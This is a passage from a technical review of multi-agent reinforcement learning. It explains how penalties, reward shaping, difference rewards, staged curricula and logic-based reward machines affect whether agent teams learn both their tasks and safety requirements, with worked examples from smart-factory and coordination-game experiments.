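The calculation ignores later reward. Finishing a task lets the agent start on the next one, and an agent that never finishes receives the step penalty throughout the episode. This penalty adds up to about 1.85 over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. An agent with accurate estimates of these effects would keep trying at a lower p, but an untrained agent has no such estimates.

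The agent can raise p by learning which machine suits which task, but it has to use machines to learn this. If it initially estimates that standing still is better, it queues only when it explores at random. With six actions and an exploration rate of 5%, it then queues about once in 120 steps, or less than once every two episodes. Its low estimate for queueing can therefore persist for a long time.

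These thresholds indicate only a risk that learning will fail. Ritz and colleagues' four-agent teams still learned the task with every machine charge, although they needed more steps.

Penalties can also help agents learn. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested different sizes of a penalty attached to certain states in Overcooked, a game in which agents prepare food in a shared kitchen. It measured how well agents worked with partners they had not trained with. Agents trained without the penalty did worst. Performance improved as the penalty grew, but fell again when the penalty became too large, because it also discouraged useful behaviour.

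### Penalties for failed teamwork

An agent can learn to choose the right machine by itself, but it can't make a joint action succeed without its partner. Suppose two robots have to move a glass panel. They can carry it through the north door or the south door, but if they pull towards different doors, it breaks. They can also use a slow trolley, which is safe but worth less. Both robots receive the same reward:

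| | Partner: north door | Partner: trolley | Partner: south door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North door** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Trolley** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **South door** | k | 0 | 10 |

These are the payoffs of the penalty game, which *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies without the robots and the panel. The penalty k is zero or negative. Whatever its value, the robots do best by choosing the same door, and they never break the panel when they do, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the task.

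Early in training, however, each robot faces a partner that chooses more or less at random. If the partner picks each option a third of the time, the average rewards are

north door: (10 + 0 + k) / 3

trolley: (0 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

With no penalty, either door is worth 3.33 on average, much more than the trolley. Once the penalty k is below −8, the trolley looks better. When one robot then chooses the trolley more often, the trolley also becomes a better choice for its partner, and the two settle on a reward of 2 instead of 10.

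*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse joint outcome because their individual parts of it do better against arbitrary actions by their partners. This can happen without any penalty if the best joint action gives a low reward when only one agent attempts it, but a penalty for failed attempts makes it more likely.

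Claus and Boutilier trained pairs of agents with penalties between 0 and −100, using 100 trials to estimate how often they reached the best outcome. This became gradually less likely as the penalty grew, rather than dropping suddenly at −8, because an agent's early experience is random and a few lucky successes can make a door look good. With a penalty of −100, the agents were almost certain to settle on the equivalent of the trolley.

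Agents that could see their partner's actions ended up with much the same results as those that couldn't. They learned the value of every combination of actions, including that two robots at the same door earn 10, but they still chose each action by averaging its value over what they expected their partner to do.

Agents also have difficulty leaving the poor outcome later. Suppose k is −10 and a robot that normally uses the trolley sometimes tries a door, picking north and south equally often. Its partner's gains and losses from going north cancel out, so the north door is worth 0 to the partner however often the robot explores. The north door becomes better than the trolley only if the robot clearly favours it, for example by choosing it more than one time in six and never going south. Designers usually reduce exploration during training, which makes this less likely over time. Claus and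 Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, the agents will almost surely settle on a combination that neither can improve alone, but this combination may be the one where both use the trolley.

### Hunters that stop hunting

Larger simulations show the same effect. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, put eight agents and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around it. The team earned a reward of 10 when two agents next to the same prey chose the catch action at the same time. An agent that tried alone incurred a penalty.

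If a neighbouring partner tries to catch the prey with probability q and the penalty is c, an attempt is worth

10q − c(1 − q)

A partner choosing at random among all six actions tries one time in six, so with a penalty of 2, an attempt is worth 0 on average. Often no partner is in position, which makes the true average lower, so even a smaller penalty can discourage attempts.

With no penalty, agents trained with VDN did as well as any others. They became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely once it reached 1.5. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0. These agents had largely stopped trying to catch prey, so they avoided the penalty but failed at the task.

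*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes similar behaviour. Decentralised agents did about as well as centrally controlled ones when lone attempts carried no penalty. With larger penalties, the decentralised agents learned more slowly and then settled on a poor solution. Typical failures included all the agents crowding into a corner of the grid. Counting only failed attempts would make these agents appear to comply very well.

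A penalty on poor coordination doesn't always have this effect. In *Coordination Matters* (2026), five agents chose among twelve tasks, and every agent that lost a conflict over a task received a penalty. The penalty reduced conflicts by 3.8% to 22.4%, depending on the learning method, while the task return changed by less than 0.4%. This may be because one agent can win a conflict and carry on, so the team never needs to risk the penalty to succeed. The hunters have to risk a penalty every time, because neither can be sure that the other will join in.

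### Remedies for relative overgeneralisation

Böhmer and colleagues changed the value function so that it could represent what pairs of agents do. Their method, the deep coordination graph, adds a value for each connected pair to the individual values:

Q(a) = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here fᵢ depends on one agent's action and fᵢⱼ on the actions of two. The pair's value can be high when both agents try to catch the prey and low when only one does, so one agent's failed attempts no longer distort the estimate for a joint attempt. Every run succeeded at a penalty of 2 when all pairs were connected. With fewer connections, some runs came close to the best possible result and others failed completely. The agents must exchange messages to choose their actions, so the method doesn't suit robots that must act without communicating.

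Other researchers make agents more optimistic. An agent can judge an action by the best reward it has produced instead of the average, which in effect assumes that its partner will cooperate. Claus and Boutilier tested this with k = −10, using agents that learned the value of each combination. Pure optimism did poorly because both doors looked equally good and the agents had no way to agree on one. If they chose different doors half the time, they earned (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average. Agents reached the best outcome every time when they also considered how likely their partner was to choose the same door.

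Wei and Luke's lenient learners judge actions mainly by their best results at first, then gradually shift towards average results. This is meant to keep partners' early mistakes from counting too heavily against an action, without letting lucky rewards mislead the learners for long. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Its algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than expected and ignores results that are worse than expected. It outperformed strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six.

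Optimism could be dangerous when a penalty represents a real accident. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, but −20 the tenth time because the floor is slippery. Its average reward is −1.1, but an agent that considers only its best result would value the shortcut at 1, treating the hazard as if it were a partner's mistake. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects optimism to risk-seeking in this way. Lenient learners should eventually correct the error, but only after taking the shortcut many times, so designers should use such methods in simulation first and count accidents separately.

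A curriculum can also help. *CURO* (2022) combined one with QMIX in a similar hunt and succeeded even when three agents had to act together, while the three other value-based methods in the comparison failed. The problem remained in a task from *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), where the agents with the strongest signals had to act while the others held back. Adding a penalty for coordination failures among agents with similar signals sharply reduced the success of all the standard methods, but policies that represented how one agent's action depends on another's still did well.

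### Penalties for other agents' mistakes

With a team reward, every agent loses reward when any agent breaks a rule. If two robots collide at the exit while a third waits its turn, the third is penalised too. Over many episodes the effects of teammates' behaviour can average out, but until then they hide the effect of each agent's own choices.

By the formula given earlier, an agent needs about 8σ²/d² episodes of each behaviour to detect a difference of d in its own reward. Suppose N agents each contribute the same variance, σ², independently to a team total. The number becomes

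n = 8Nσ²/d²

With σ = 1 and a collision penalty of 0.4, a single agent needs 50 episodes, while an agent in a team of eight needs 400. Methods such as VDN may need fewer, because they can use each agent's observations to identify which agent caused the penalty. In practice, teammates also change their behaviour during those 400 episodes, so their effects may not average out. This fits the smart factory results, where VDN teams broke more rules than independently rewarded agents once penalties applied.

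The opposite problem is recognising which agent deserves credit for a success. Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small grid with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent earned a reward for opening its own door, and both received a larger one if both doors were open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent had to drop the key after using it. The other agent could find the key but could not tell whether anyone had left it there, so the researchers call the dropped key a hidden gift.

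Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, and agents trained with any of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with VDN and QMIX eventually never dropped the key, and they earned little for their own doors. The researchers suggest that noise from the unrewarded agent may have swamped the shared learning signal. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem.

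Giving each agent a record of its last action helped simple policy gradient agents, which learn action probabilities directly. They opened both doors much more often than random agents, though their success varied a lot. The more specialised multi-agent methods still failed. An agent that can't remember dropping the key has little chance of connecting the drop to a later reward, and the same is probably true of a violation and a later penalty.

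The researchers then penalised these policy gradient agents for every step they kept the key after opening their door, and the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. The penalty is 0.5 per step in the paper's text but 1 in a figure caption.

One possible reason is that an unskilled agent's first success brought more penalty than reward. Suppose opening a door earns a reward of 1. An agent that chooses among six actions at random keeps the key for five steps on average before dropping it, and at the smaller penalty this adds up to about 2.5, so the agent would do better never to pick up the key. If this explanation is right, the penalty failed for the same reason that a machine charge can discourage an untrained factory agent, even though both agents could easily avoid the penalty once trained. When a single reward for dropping the key after use replaced the penalty, agents learned to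 open both doors faster than with the original reward.

### Changing the reward during training

Designers can avoid some early problems by adding penalties later, as in the staged scheme for the smart factory. But an agent's value estimates include expected future rewards, so they become wrong when the reward changes. Suppose an agent collides once every ten steps and the designers add a collision penalty of 0.4, which lowers its reward by an average of 0.04 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, its long-run value falls by 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, almost as much as the reward for a finished task.

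The agent can quickly learn the immediate loss of reward from a collision, but later losses take longer to reach its estimates. DQN estimates the value of the next step using a second, temporarily fixed copy of the network. Ritz and colleagues updated this copy every 4,000 training steps. In a simplified calculation, each update carries the change one step further back, so 0.95ᵐ of the error remains after m updates. Removing half of the error would take 14 updates, or 56,000 training steps. The real delay is probably shorter, because episodes in the factory end after at most 50 steps.

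All the agents also change their behaviour at the same time. After each change in the staged scheme, every agent again chose a random action a quarter of the time. In a team of eight, the chance that at least one of an agent's seven teammates is acting at random is then

1 − 0.75⁷ ≈ 87%

on each step. The agents therefore learn about the new penalty among partners that have become less predictable, which can bring back relative overgeneralisation. Suppose two robots have agreed on the north door and k is −100. If each now chooses at random a quarter of the time, the average value of going north falls to 0, while the trolley is worth about 0.17. The robots could abandon an arrangement that worked well only because they have started exploring again.

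A new rule can also forbid a convention that a team relies on. Suppose the robots always use the north door, k is −10, and a new penalty lowers the reward for using that door from 10 to 5. Both robots would now be better off at the south door, but a robot that moves there alone breaks the panel, so they have a reason to stay where they are. If the reward for the north door falls to −1 instead, a robot does better by moving to the trolley alone, which gives 0. Its partner then follows, and they earn 2, although the south door is still worth 10.

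*When Cooperation Must Change* (2026) addresses this gap. During training, a central teacher considers alternative joint actions in the situations where agents used the old convention. It favours actions that are valuable, unlikely to restore the convention and not too different from what the agents did before. Each agent then learns its own part of the replacement. In the example, the teacher would move both robots to the south door together instead of leaving each to find it alone.

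Some constrained methods adjust penalty weights continually during training, which can cause repeated swings in behaviour.

### Slow learning, poor solutions and true conflicts

Poor results after training can have three causes. The agents may be converging slowly, in which case they are still improving and need more time. They may have converged to a poor solution even though a better policy exists that also meets the requirement. Or the requirement may belong to the conflicting class described earlier, in which case no amount of training can remove the loss in task performance it causes.

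| Test | Slow convergence | Poor solution | True conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for several times as long | Results keep improving | Results stay much the same | The best rule-abiding team reaches a limit below the unrestricted optimum |
| Compare separate training runs | Runs improve at different speeds | Some runs may succeed while others fail | Even the best runs pay the cost |
| Build a rule-abiding policy by hand or with a planner | It does better than the trained agents for now | It does better, even after longer training | It also pays the cost |

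Longer training is the simplest test, but a plateau doesn't prove a conflict. Agents may have stopped exploring, like the hunters that no longer tried to catch prey, so practitioners should also look at the individual runs. When Böhmer and colleagues connected only some of the agents, some runs succeeded despite the penalty. The task was therefore possible, and the failed runs had reached a poor solution.

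If every run fails, a policy built by hand is more informative. If two robots programmed to use the north door earn 10, a trained team earning 2 has missed a better policy. Practitioners can then continue training from the programmed policy. If the agents keep using it, the difficulty was finding it. If they abandon it, the learning method or renewed exploration may be the cause, or the reward may favour some other behaviour. For larger tasks, a planner can search for a good policy in a smaller version with fewer agents. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence of a conflict, unless the version is small enough to check every possibility.

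Changing the size of the penalty can also help distinguish a learning problem from a true conflict between the requirement and the task. Once a team no longer breaks a rule, a larger penalty doesn't reduce its reward. If its task performance continues to fall as the penalty grows, the problem is probably in learning. Machine charges in the smart factory had this effect. Using the right machine takes no longer than using the wrong one, so the slowdown probably didn't come from a true conflict, even if the charge applied to every use.

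In the alarm experiment, obeying the alarm conflicts with finishing quickly, because agents that stand still during an alarm lose time that more training can't recover. Agents trained with the staged scheme obeyed the alarm and still finished, so this conflict explains some delay but not the learning failure of the agents that faced every penalty from the start.

Once designers have estimated the loss from a true conflict, such as the 0.3 per delivery for the alarm in the two-aisle example, they have to decide whether to accept the loss, relax the requirement or change the factory so that alarms interrupt fewer trips.

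## How can a requirement be written into the reward?

Designers usually write a requirement into the reward as a penalty for each violation. The penalty has to outweigh what agents gain by breaking the rule, but a penalty that is too large may stop them from learning the task. Potential-based reward shaping adds rewards that can speed up learning without changing which policies are best, so it can't make agents follow a rule that conflicts with the task. Designers can also calculate how much each agent contributed to a violation, delay some penalties, derive rewards from logical rules, or use a program to search for a good reward. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from single simulated robots rather than teams.

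### Choosing the size of a penalty

The simplest method is a weighted sum. If cₖ is the number of times an agent breaks rule k in a step, and wₖ is the weight of that rule, the agent receives

r = r_task − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …

Suppose the alarm in the smart factory sounds for one step. If an agent stops, it finishes one step later, which lowers its total reward by 0.1. Under scheme r5, ignoring the alarm lowers the total by 1.0, so the agent does better by stopping. With the task reward alone, the agent still loses 0.1 by stopping and gains nothing.

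By this calculation, any penalty above 0.1 would be enough. However, stopping for one step can cost an agent more than one step's delay.

| Effect of stopping for one step | Loss of task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes one step later | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| It also loses its place in a queue and waits three more steps | 0.4 | More than 0.4 |
| It runs out of time to finish a task | 1.0 | More than 1.0 |

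In the last case, the alarm sounds on the final step of an episode, just as an agent is about to finish a task. The agent gains 1.0 for the task and loses 1.0 for ignoring the alarm, so finishing the task and stopping give the same total reward, unless the machine charge also applies. A designer who wants agents to stop in this case needs a slightly larger penalty for ignoring the alarm.

A penalty should therefore exceed the most that an agent can gain from a single violation. That maximum gain is hard to calculate in a large system, and designers can't just set a huge penalty, because it can lead untrained agents to avoid attempting the task.

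Agents can also avoid a penalty in ways the designers did not intend. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that saves energy by standing still. A reward with a collision penalty can even encourage collisions if a collision ends the episode. Suppose an untrained robot can't finish any task and has 40 steps left. It loses 4.0 in step penalties if it continues, but only 0.4 plus one step penalty if it crashes immediately.

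Sometimes it is better to leave the penalty out. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues trained a mobile robot with a reward of 100 for reaching a goal. Collisions ended the episode, so a robot that crashed could no longer earn this reward. In preliminary tests, an extra penalty for collisions mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies, so the researchers removed it. Avoiding collisions was probably close to a subsumed requirement in this task.

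### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers also add rewards to guide agents towards their goal. Suppose a factory robot receives a bonus of 0.3 for each step towards its next machine. If it steps towards the machine and back, it gains 0.3 and loses 0.2 for the two steps. By repeating this, it can collect reward without finishing any work. Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024), in *GOV-REK*, warn that such cycles are a particular danger when the task itself seldom gives a reward.

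Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a solution in 1999, as Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. The designers assign a potential Φ to every state and add the discounted change in potential to the ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the cell beside the machine has a potential of 0.3, the cell before it has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.95. Moving to the cell beside the machine adds 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Moving back adds −0.3, which is −0.285 after discounting by one step. The two cancel, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

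The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T steps:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + …

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a task that never ends if the potential stays within fixed limits, because discounting then shrinks the last term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

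With several agents, each can have its own potential Φᵢ. If agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs, it gains

[Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)] − [Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)] = Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Because the potential cancels out, an agent that could not gain by changing its policy before shaping can't gain afterwards either, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Ritz and colleagues attribute the theory for teams and for potentials that change during training to Devlin, Kudenko and others. They add that shaping can make a team's performance better or worse in practice. If a task has several equilibria, shaping may affect which one the agents learn. In the glass panel example, a higher potential near the north door could help both robots choose that door, although the south door would remain just as good.

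### Why shaping can't enforce a conflicting rule

The effect of shaping depends on the requirement's class. If a requirement is subsumed, shaping can help agents learn to meet it sooner. If it is undetermined, shaping may make agents more likely to learn a policy that meets it, but they lose no reward by learning one that doesn't. If it is conflicting, the best policies still violate it.

Suppose designers try to use shaping to punish agents for ignoring an alarm. They add a record of violations to the state and set the potential to 0 before a violation and −1 after it. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses 0.95 when it ignores the alarm. On every later step, it receives

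0.95 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.05

The discounted value of these later rewards is also 0.95, so they gradually cancel the whole penalty. If the episode ends first, the potential returns to zero, which cancels the rest of the penalty at once.

Shaping may not even speed up learning. Gupta and colleagues point out that Q-learning with shaping makes the same updates as ordinary Q-learning that starts from different value estimates. In policy gradient methods, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the estimated value of every action in state s, so it gives no action an advantage over another. The average update therefore stays the same, though individual updates can become noisier. The potential also can't depend on the action, so a designer can't use it directly to mark a particular move as forbidden.

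### The smart factory's reward is not shaping

The smart factory's rewards are changes in potential, but they omit the primary reward that shaping is supposed to supplement. The potential is a running total, so without discounting, each reward is the weighted value of the events in that step. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the weighted number of finished tasks minus the weighted numbers of steps and violations.

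The agents therefore learned from an ordinary weighted sum, so the penalties could affect which policy was best, and the guarantees of shaping do not apply. The missing primary reward is a more important difference from standard shaping than the discount factor, which is the only difference Ritz and colleagues describe. The theory of changing potentials doesn't justify their staged penalties either, because it shows when the best policies stay the same, whereas the designers raised the penalties to make a different policy best.

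The alarm experiment raises a further problem because its discount factor was 1 and agents moved to a state with zero potential after each episode. If this final move is included in the reward, it cancels everything that came before. The table shows two possible episodes under r5, assuming no other violations and no penalty for correct machine use.

| | Agent obeys the alarm | Agent ignores the alarm |
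|---|---|---|
| Four finished tasks | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Steps | −3.0 (30 steps) | −2.5 (25 steps) |
| Alarm violations | 0 | −5.0 (five violations) |
| Total before the final move | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Final move to zero potential | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Total reward | 0 | 0 |

The same happens with every policy, because the potential is zero at both the start and the end. In theory, the agents had no reason to finish tasks or obey the alarm, but both groups learned to obey it and one also finished its tasks.

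Ritz and colleagues do not explain this. They report that episodes in this experiment lasted up to 51 steps instead of 50, which suggests that the simulator did include the final move, but the training algorithm may still not have used the reward for that move. Alternatively, the agents may not have been able to observe how many violations they had committed. Their networks could then predict only an average final reward, about the same after a careful episode as after a careless one, so the immediate penalties would still have guided them.

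Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the two kinds of reward separate. The task reward and the penalties form the primary reward, which determines the best policies. Designers then add F to guide exploration, for example with a potential that rises as a robot approaches its next machine.

### Giving each agent its share of the blame

A well-chosen penalty can still teach the wrong agent if the whole team shares it. Difference rewards address this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something else. As Ritz and colleagues explain, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) replaced the agent's action with a default action, such as standing still. If R is the team reward and cᵢ is the default action, agent i receives

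Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Suppose robots 1 and 2 collide at an exit while robot 3 waits elsewhere, and the team receives a penalty of 0.4. If robot 1 had stood still, the two would not have collided, so its difference reward is −0.4 − 0 = −0.4. Robot 2 receives the same. If robot 3 had stood still, robots 1 and 2 would still have collided, so its difference reward is −0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i actually did, so an action that increases the agent's difference reward for the current step increases the team reward by the same amount. If the other agents' results add to the total, they cancel out of the difference. In the earlier example with a team of eight, this would reduce the number of episodes an agent needs to detect a collision penalty from 400 to about 50.

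Difference rewards depend on how the designers count violations. Suppose three robots try to enter a cell that has room for one, and the team receives a single penalty if any robot is turned away. If one robot had stood still, one of the other two would still have been turned away, so all three difference rewards are 0. If the team instead receives a penalty for each robot turned away, one robot standing still would have cut the number turned away from two to one, so all three difference rewards are negative.

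To calculate difference rewards, designers need a simulator or a formula that gives the reward for actions the agents did not take. Comparing single steps also misses delayed effects. A robot that parks in a corridor may cause a collision ten steps later, but comparing its action at that later step with standing still would show no difference. When designers can't calculate the reward for the alternative action, they can try to estimate each agent's contribution statistically, for example with a Kalman filter, which separates a signal from noise.

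Difference rewards add no requirements of their own. If the team reward has no penalty for ignoring the alarm, neither do the difference rewards.

### Adding requirements in stages

Designers can also change when agents first face a penalty. The smart factory experiment left it unclear whether staged penalties helped because of the delay or the renewed exploration. Experiments with single robots offer some evidence that the delay itself helps.

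Freitag, Ceder and colleagues first trained simulated robots on the task alone, then added a penalty for large movements. Robots that faced the penalty from the start sometimes learned only to keep still, as in a task that involved spinning an object with a finger. Robots trained in two stages learned that task. The advantage of training in stages grew as the researchers gave the penalty more weight. It was smaller when the task was easy despite the penalty, or when the robots couldn't learn the task at all.

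TD3, one of the two learning methods, explored by adding random noise to the robot's actions. The noise level stayed constant throughout training, so an increase in exploration can't explain TD3's improvement.

Resetting the robots' networks before the second stage removed much of the first stage's benefit, while emptying the store of past experience made little difference. The first stage therefore seems to help mainly because the robots already know how to do the task when the penalty begins.

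*Decoupling Task and Behavior*, a later paper by Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), tests a similar method on more tasks. The reward is

r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

Here r_behaviour covers requirements such as smooth movement. At w = 0.25, behaviour counts one third as much as the task, and at w = 0.5 they count equally. Training starts at w = 0, and the program then raises w to its final value.

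| Simulated task | Success with the full reward from the start | Success with staged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot, average over three weights | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Robot arms, w = 0.25 | 62.1% | 97.6% |

These averages come from only three training runs per setting. The staged robot arms also became less successful with larger weights, although they still did better than the others.

Designers want this method to produce the required behaviour as well as success at the task. On twelve standard control tasks, with w = 0.5, staging raised the average task score from 0.419 to 0.594 and the combined score from 0.637 to 0.690. These figures imply that the behaviour score fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. The drop isn't necessarily bad, since a robot that barely moves gets a good score for smoothness. But because the combined score can rise while the behaviour score falls, designers should check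 compliance separately.

### When to add the penalties

Ritz and colleagues chose the episodes for their changes by hand. In the 2024 experiments, the program switched automatically once the part of the system that chooses actions scored well in the estimates of the part that judges them. Robots trained this way learned faster than robots that switched after a fixed number of steps.

The threshold for this test varies between tasks, so the 2026 paper also proposes a more general rule. It fits a line to recent task scores, using a method that gives less weight to outliers, and switches when two conditions hold:

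1. The slope of the line has stayed below 0.001 for ten checks.
2. The average task reward is more than 1.5 times that of a robot acting at random.

The second condition prevents the program from switching before the robot has learned anything. This condition would need adjusting for the smart factory, because untrained agents there can receive negative rewards. A team that starts at −5 would only have to score above −7.5, which it already does. Designers could instead require a fixed improvement, such as two more finished tasks.

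The program stores the task and behaviour rewards separately, so it can recalculate the reward for past experience whenever w changes. This avoids learning from outdated rewards, which may have affected the smart factory. The researchers describe reusing past experience as critical for stable training, although it had made little difference in 2024. Reuse may help less in teams, because the stored experience also reflects how teammates used to behave.

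In a team, a plateau may also mean that the agents have settled on a poor solution, such as the trolley in the glass panel example. Adding penalties at that point would make a better solution even harder to find.

### Requirements about order and timing

Weighted penalties work best for events that a program can recognise in a single step. But some requirements depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule might allow a robot to enter a hall only after another robot has inspected it.

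Designers can express such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can translate the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. The hall needs two states, "not inspected" and "inspected". Entering the hall while the state is "not inspected" brings a penalty, and an inspection changes the state to "inspected". A reward machine is an automaton that issues rewards in this way.

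*Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) describes how to generate reward machines automatically from a logical description of what the team should do and a simplified model of the environment. The results suggest that agents learn from these machines about as quickly as from handwritten ones, or faster.

*DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan) translates requirements into an automaton and gives every agent its own copy, which keeps the number of states manageable. If ten robots each have four stages to complete, a single automaton for the team may need 4¹⁰ (about a million) states, while ten copies need 40 in total.

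An agent that has not finished receives a score for how far it got:

score = closeness to the next stage + 2C · (d − D) + L

Here d is the number of stages the agent has reached, D is the number of stages in the longest route through the automaton, C is the largest possible size of the closeness term, and L is the lowest score for a finished run. With C = 10, D = 3 and L = 0, an agent that stops at the first stage scores between −50 and −30, and one that stops at the second scores between −30 and −10. An agent therefore can't earn more by staying close to the end of an early stage than by moving on.

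The researchers compared agents that knew their current stage with agents that received the same reward but did not know their stage. They also tested a single central controller. The table shows how often each of the three met the whole specification.

| Simulation | Agents that knew their stage | Agents that did not | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four movement tasks in two dimensions, three agents | 97% to nearly 100% | 0% on three tasks, 72% on the other | 91% to 100% |
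| Movement in three dimensions, three agents | 98% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| StarCraft II, eight agents | 87% | 0% | 0% |

In the StarCraft task, the agents had to retreat from the enemy and return to shooting range three times. The comparison shows that a correct reward may not be enough if agents can't observe what it depends on. In the hall example, a robot needs to know whether an inspection has taken place.

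The experiments tested whether agents could reach a series of goals in order. The language can also express conditions that must hold throughout, such as never colliding, but none of the tested specifications included one. The agents needed some information about the whole team after training, and they voted whenever they had to choose a common route through the automaton.

### Leaving coordination out of the reward

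A shared reward becomes less practical if the coordination rules keep changing. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that each have to reach a region. One specification lets them arrive at different times, while another requires them to arrive at the same time. Each agent's subtask is the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only its subtask can't tell which rule applies.

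Their method therefore rewards each agent only for its own subtask and penalises it for collisions and for breaking the subtask's rules. A central planner coordinates the agents by deciding which subtask each one does next. Designers can require that one event come before another, or that a certain number of agents do something together. They can also set an upper limit, such as no more than two robots working on the same object.

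The researchers tested three agents in a simulated area with coloured regions.

| Requirements | Success | Violations | Success on longer tasks | Violations on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks only | 95% | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| With rules about order and numbers | 91% | 7% | 83% | 8% |

The agents had not trained on any of these specifications. An earlier method, ACC-MARL, succeeded on 21% of the individual tasks and 4% of the longer ones. The comparison probably favours the new method, because ACC-MARL assumes agents have full information about their own state, and in this test they had only simulated laser scanners.

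Guo and colleagues prove that any plan their planner returns meets the specification if the agents carry it out. The remaining violations occurred because the trained agents didn't always do so. With more agents than in training, the area became more crowded and violations increased. The proof is therefore useful for rules about order and numbers, but avoiding collisions still depends on what the agents have learned.

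### Letting a program choose the reward

All these methods require people to design weights, potentials or rules. Gupta and colleagues instead use a program to set the weight of an additional reward. The program trains an agent on a mixture of the primary and additional rewards, measures the agent's performance on the primary reward alone, and adjusts the mixture to improve that performance. If the additional reward makes performance worse, the program can reduce its weight to zero.

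This method is useful when the additional reward is a hint about how to do the task, but it could be harmful when that reward represents a requirement. If the primary reward covers only finished items, a penalty for ignoring the alarm reduces performance as measured by the primary reward, and the program would learn to remove the penalty. Designers who use this method need to include their requirements in the primary reward.

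Rana and colleagues search for additional rewards for several agents at once. Each candidate is a pattern of bonuses, such as bonuses that increase towards a certain location. The search trains agents briefly with many patterns, then repeatedly discards the worst and gives the rest three times as much training. Starting with 27 patterns, it keeps 9, then 3, then 1. With 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of training per pattern in the four rounds, the search takes 108 units in total, compared with 729 for training all 27 patterns fully.

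The researchers report that suitable patterns helped agents start learning in several tasks. They also state that the bonuses satisfy the conditions of potential-based shaping because the program scales them to a fixed total, but this doesn't follow. Suppose two agents share a pattern of ten equal bonuses, each scaled down to 0.05. If an agent collects the bonus on every step it spends in a bonus cell, it can earn 2.5 by standing there for 50 steps. A potential-based reward would give it no net reward for staying in or returning to the same place.

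The program selects patterns by criteria such as total reward and episode length. A designer who cares about collisions would have to add the number of collisions to these criteria, or the search could favour a pattern that makes agents faster but more likely to collide.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also describe what they want to a language model and ask it to write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well this works when the model can't try out its reward function in a simulator. They ranked the same 500 runs using the model's reward functions and hidden correct ones, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

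In a simulation where a program controlled a fleet of vehicles on a highway, a model had to write two reward functions. One maximised average speed, and the other balanced speed against safe distances. Even with an extremely detailed description of the correct function, the model scored 1.00 on the first but only 0.17 on the second. It could easily write a reward for the task, but had much more trouble with the requirement that limited how to do it.

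The researchers' own method, EARS, asks for comparisons instead of weights.

1. Two language models, one acting as a person affected by the system and the other as a facilitator, choose a small set of measurable features.
2. The program invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features.
3. A person or a language model chooses the better outcome in each pair.
4. The program calculates weights that fit these choices.

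For a factory, the program might show the designer two possible days, one with 20 deliveries and three collisions and the other with 18 deliveries and no collisions. If the designer prefers the second, the penalty for three collisions must be greater than the reward for two deliveries. The penalty for one collision must therefore be more than two thirds of the reward for a delivery, and further comparisons would narrow the range.

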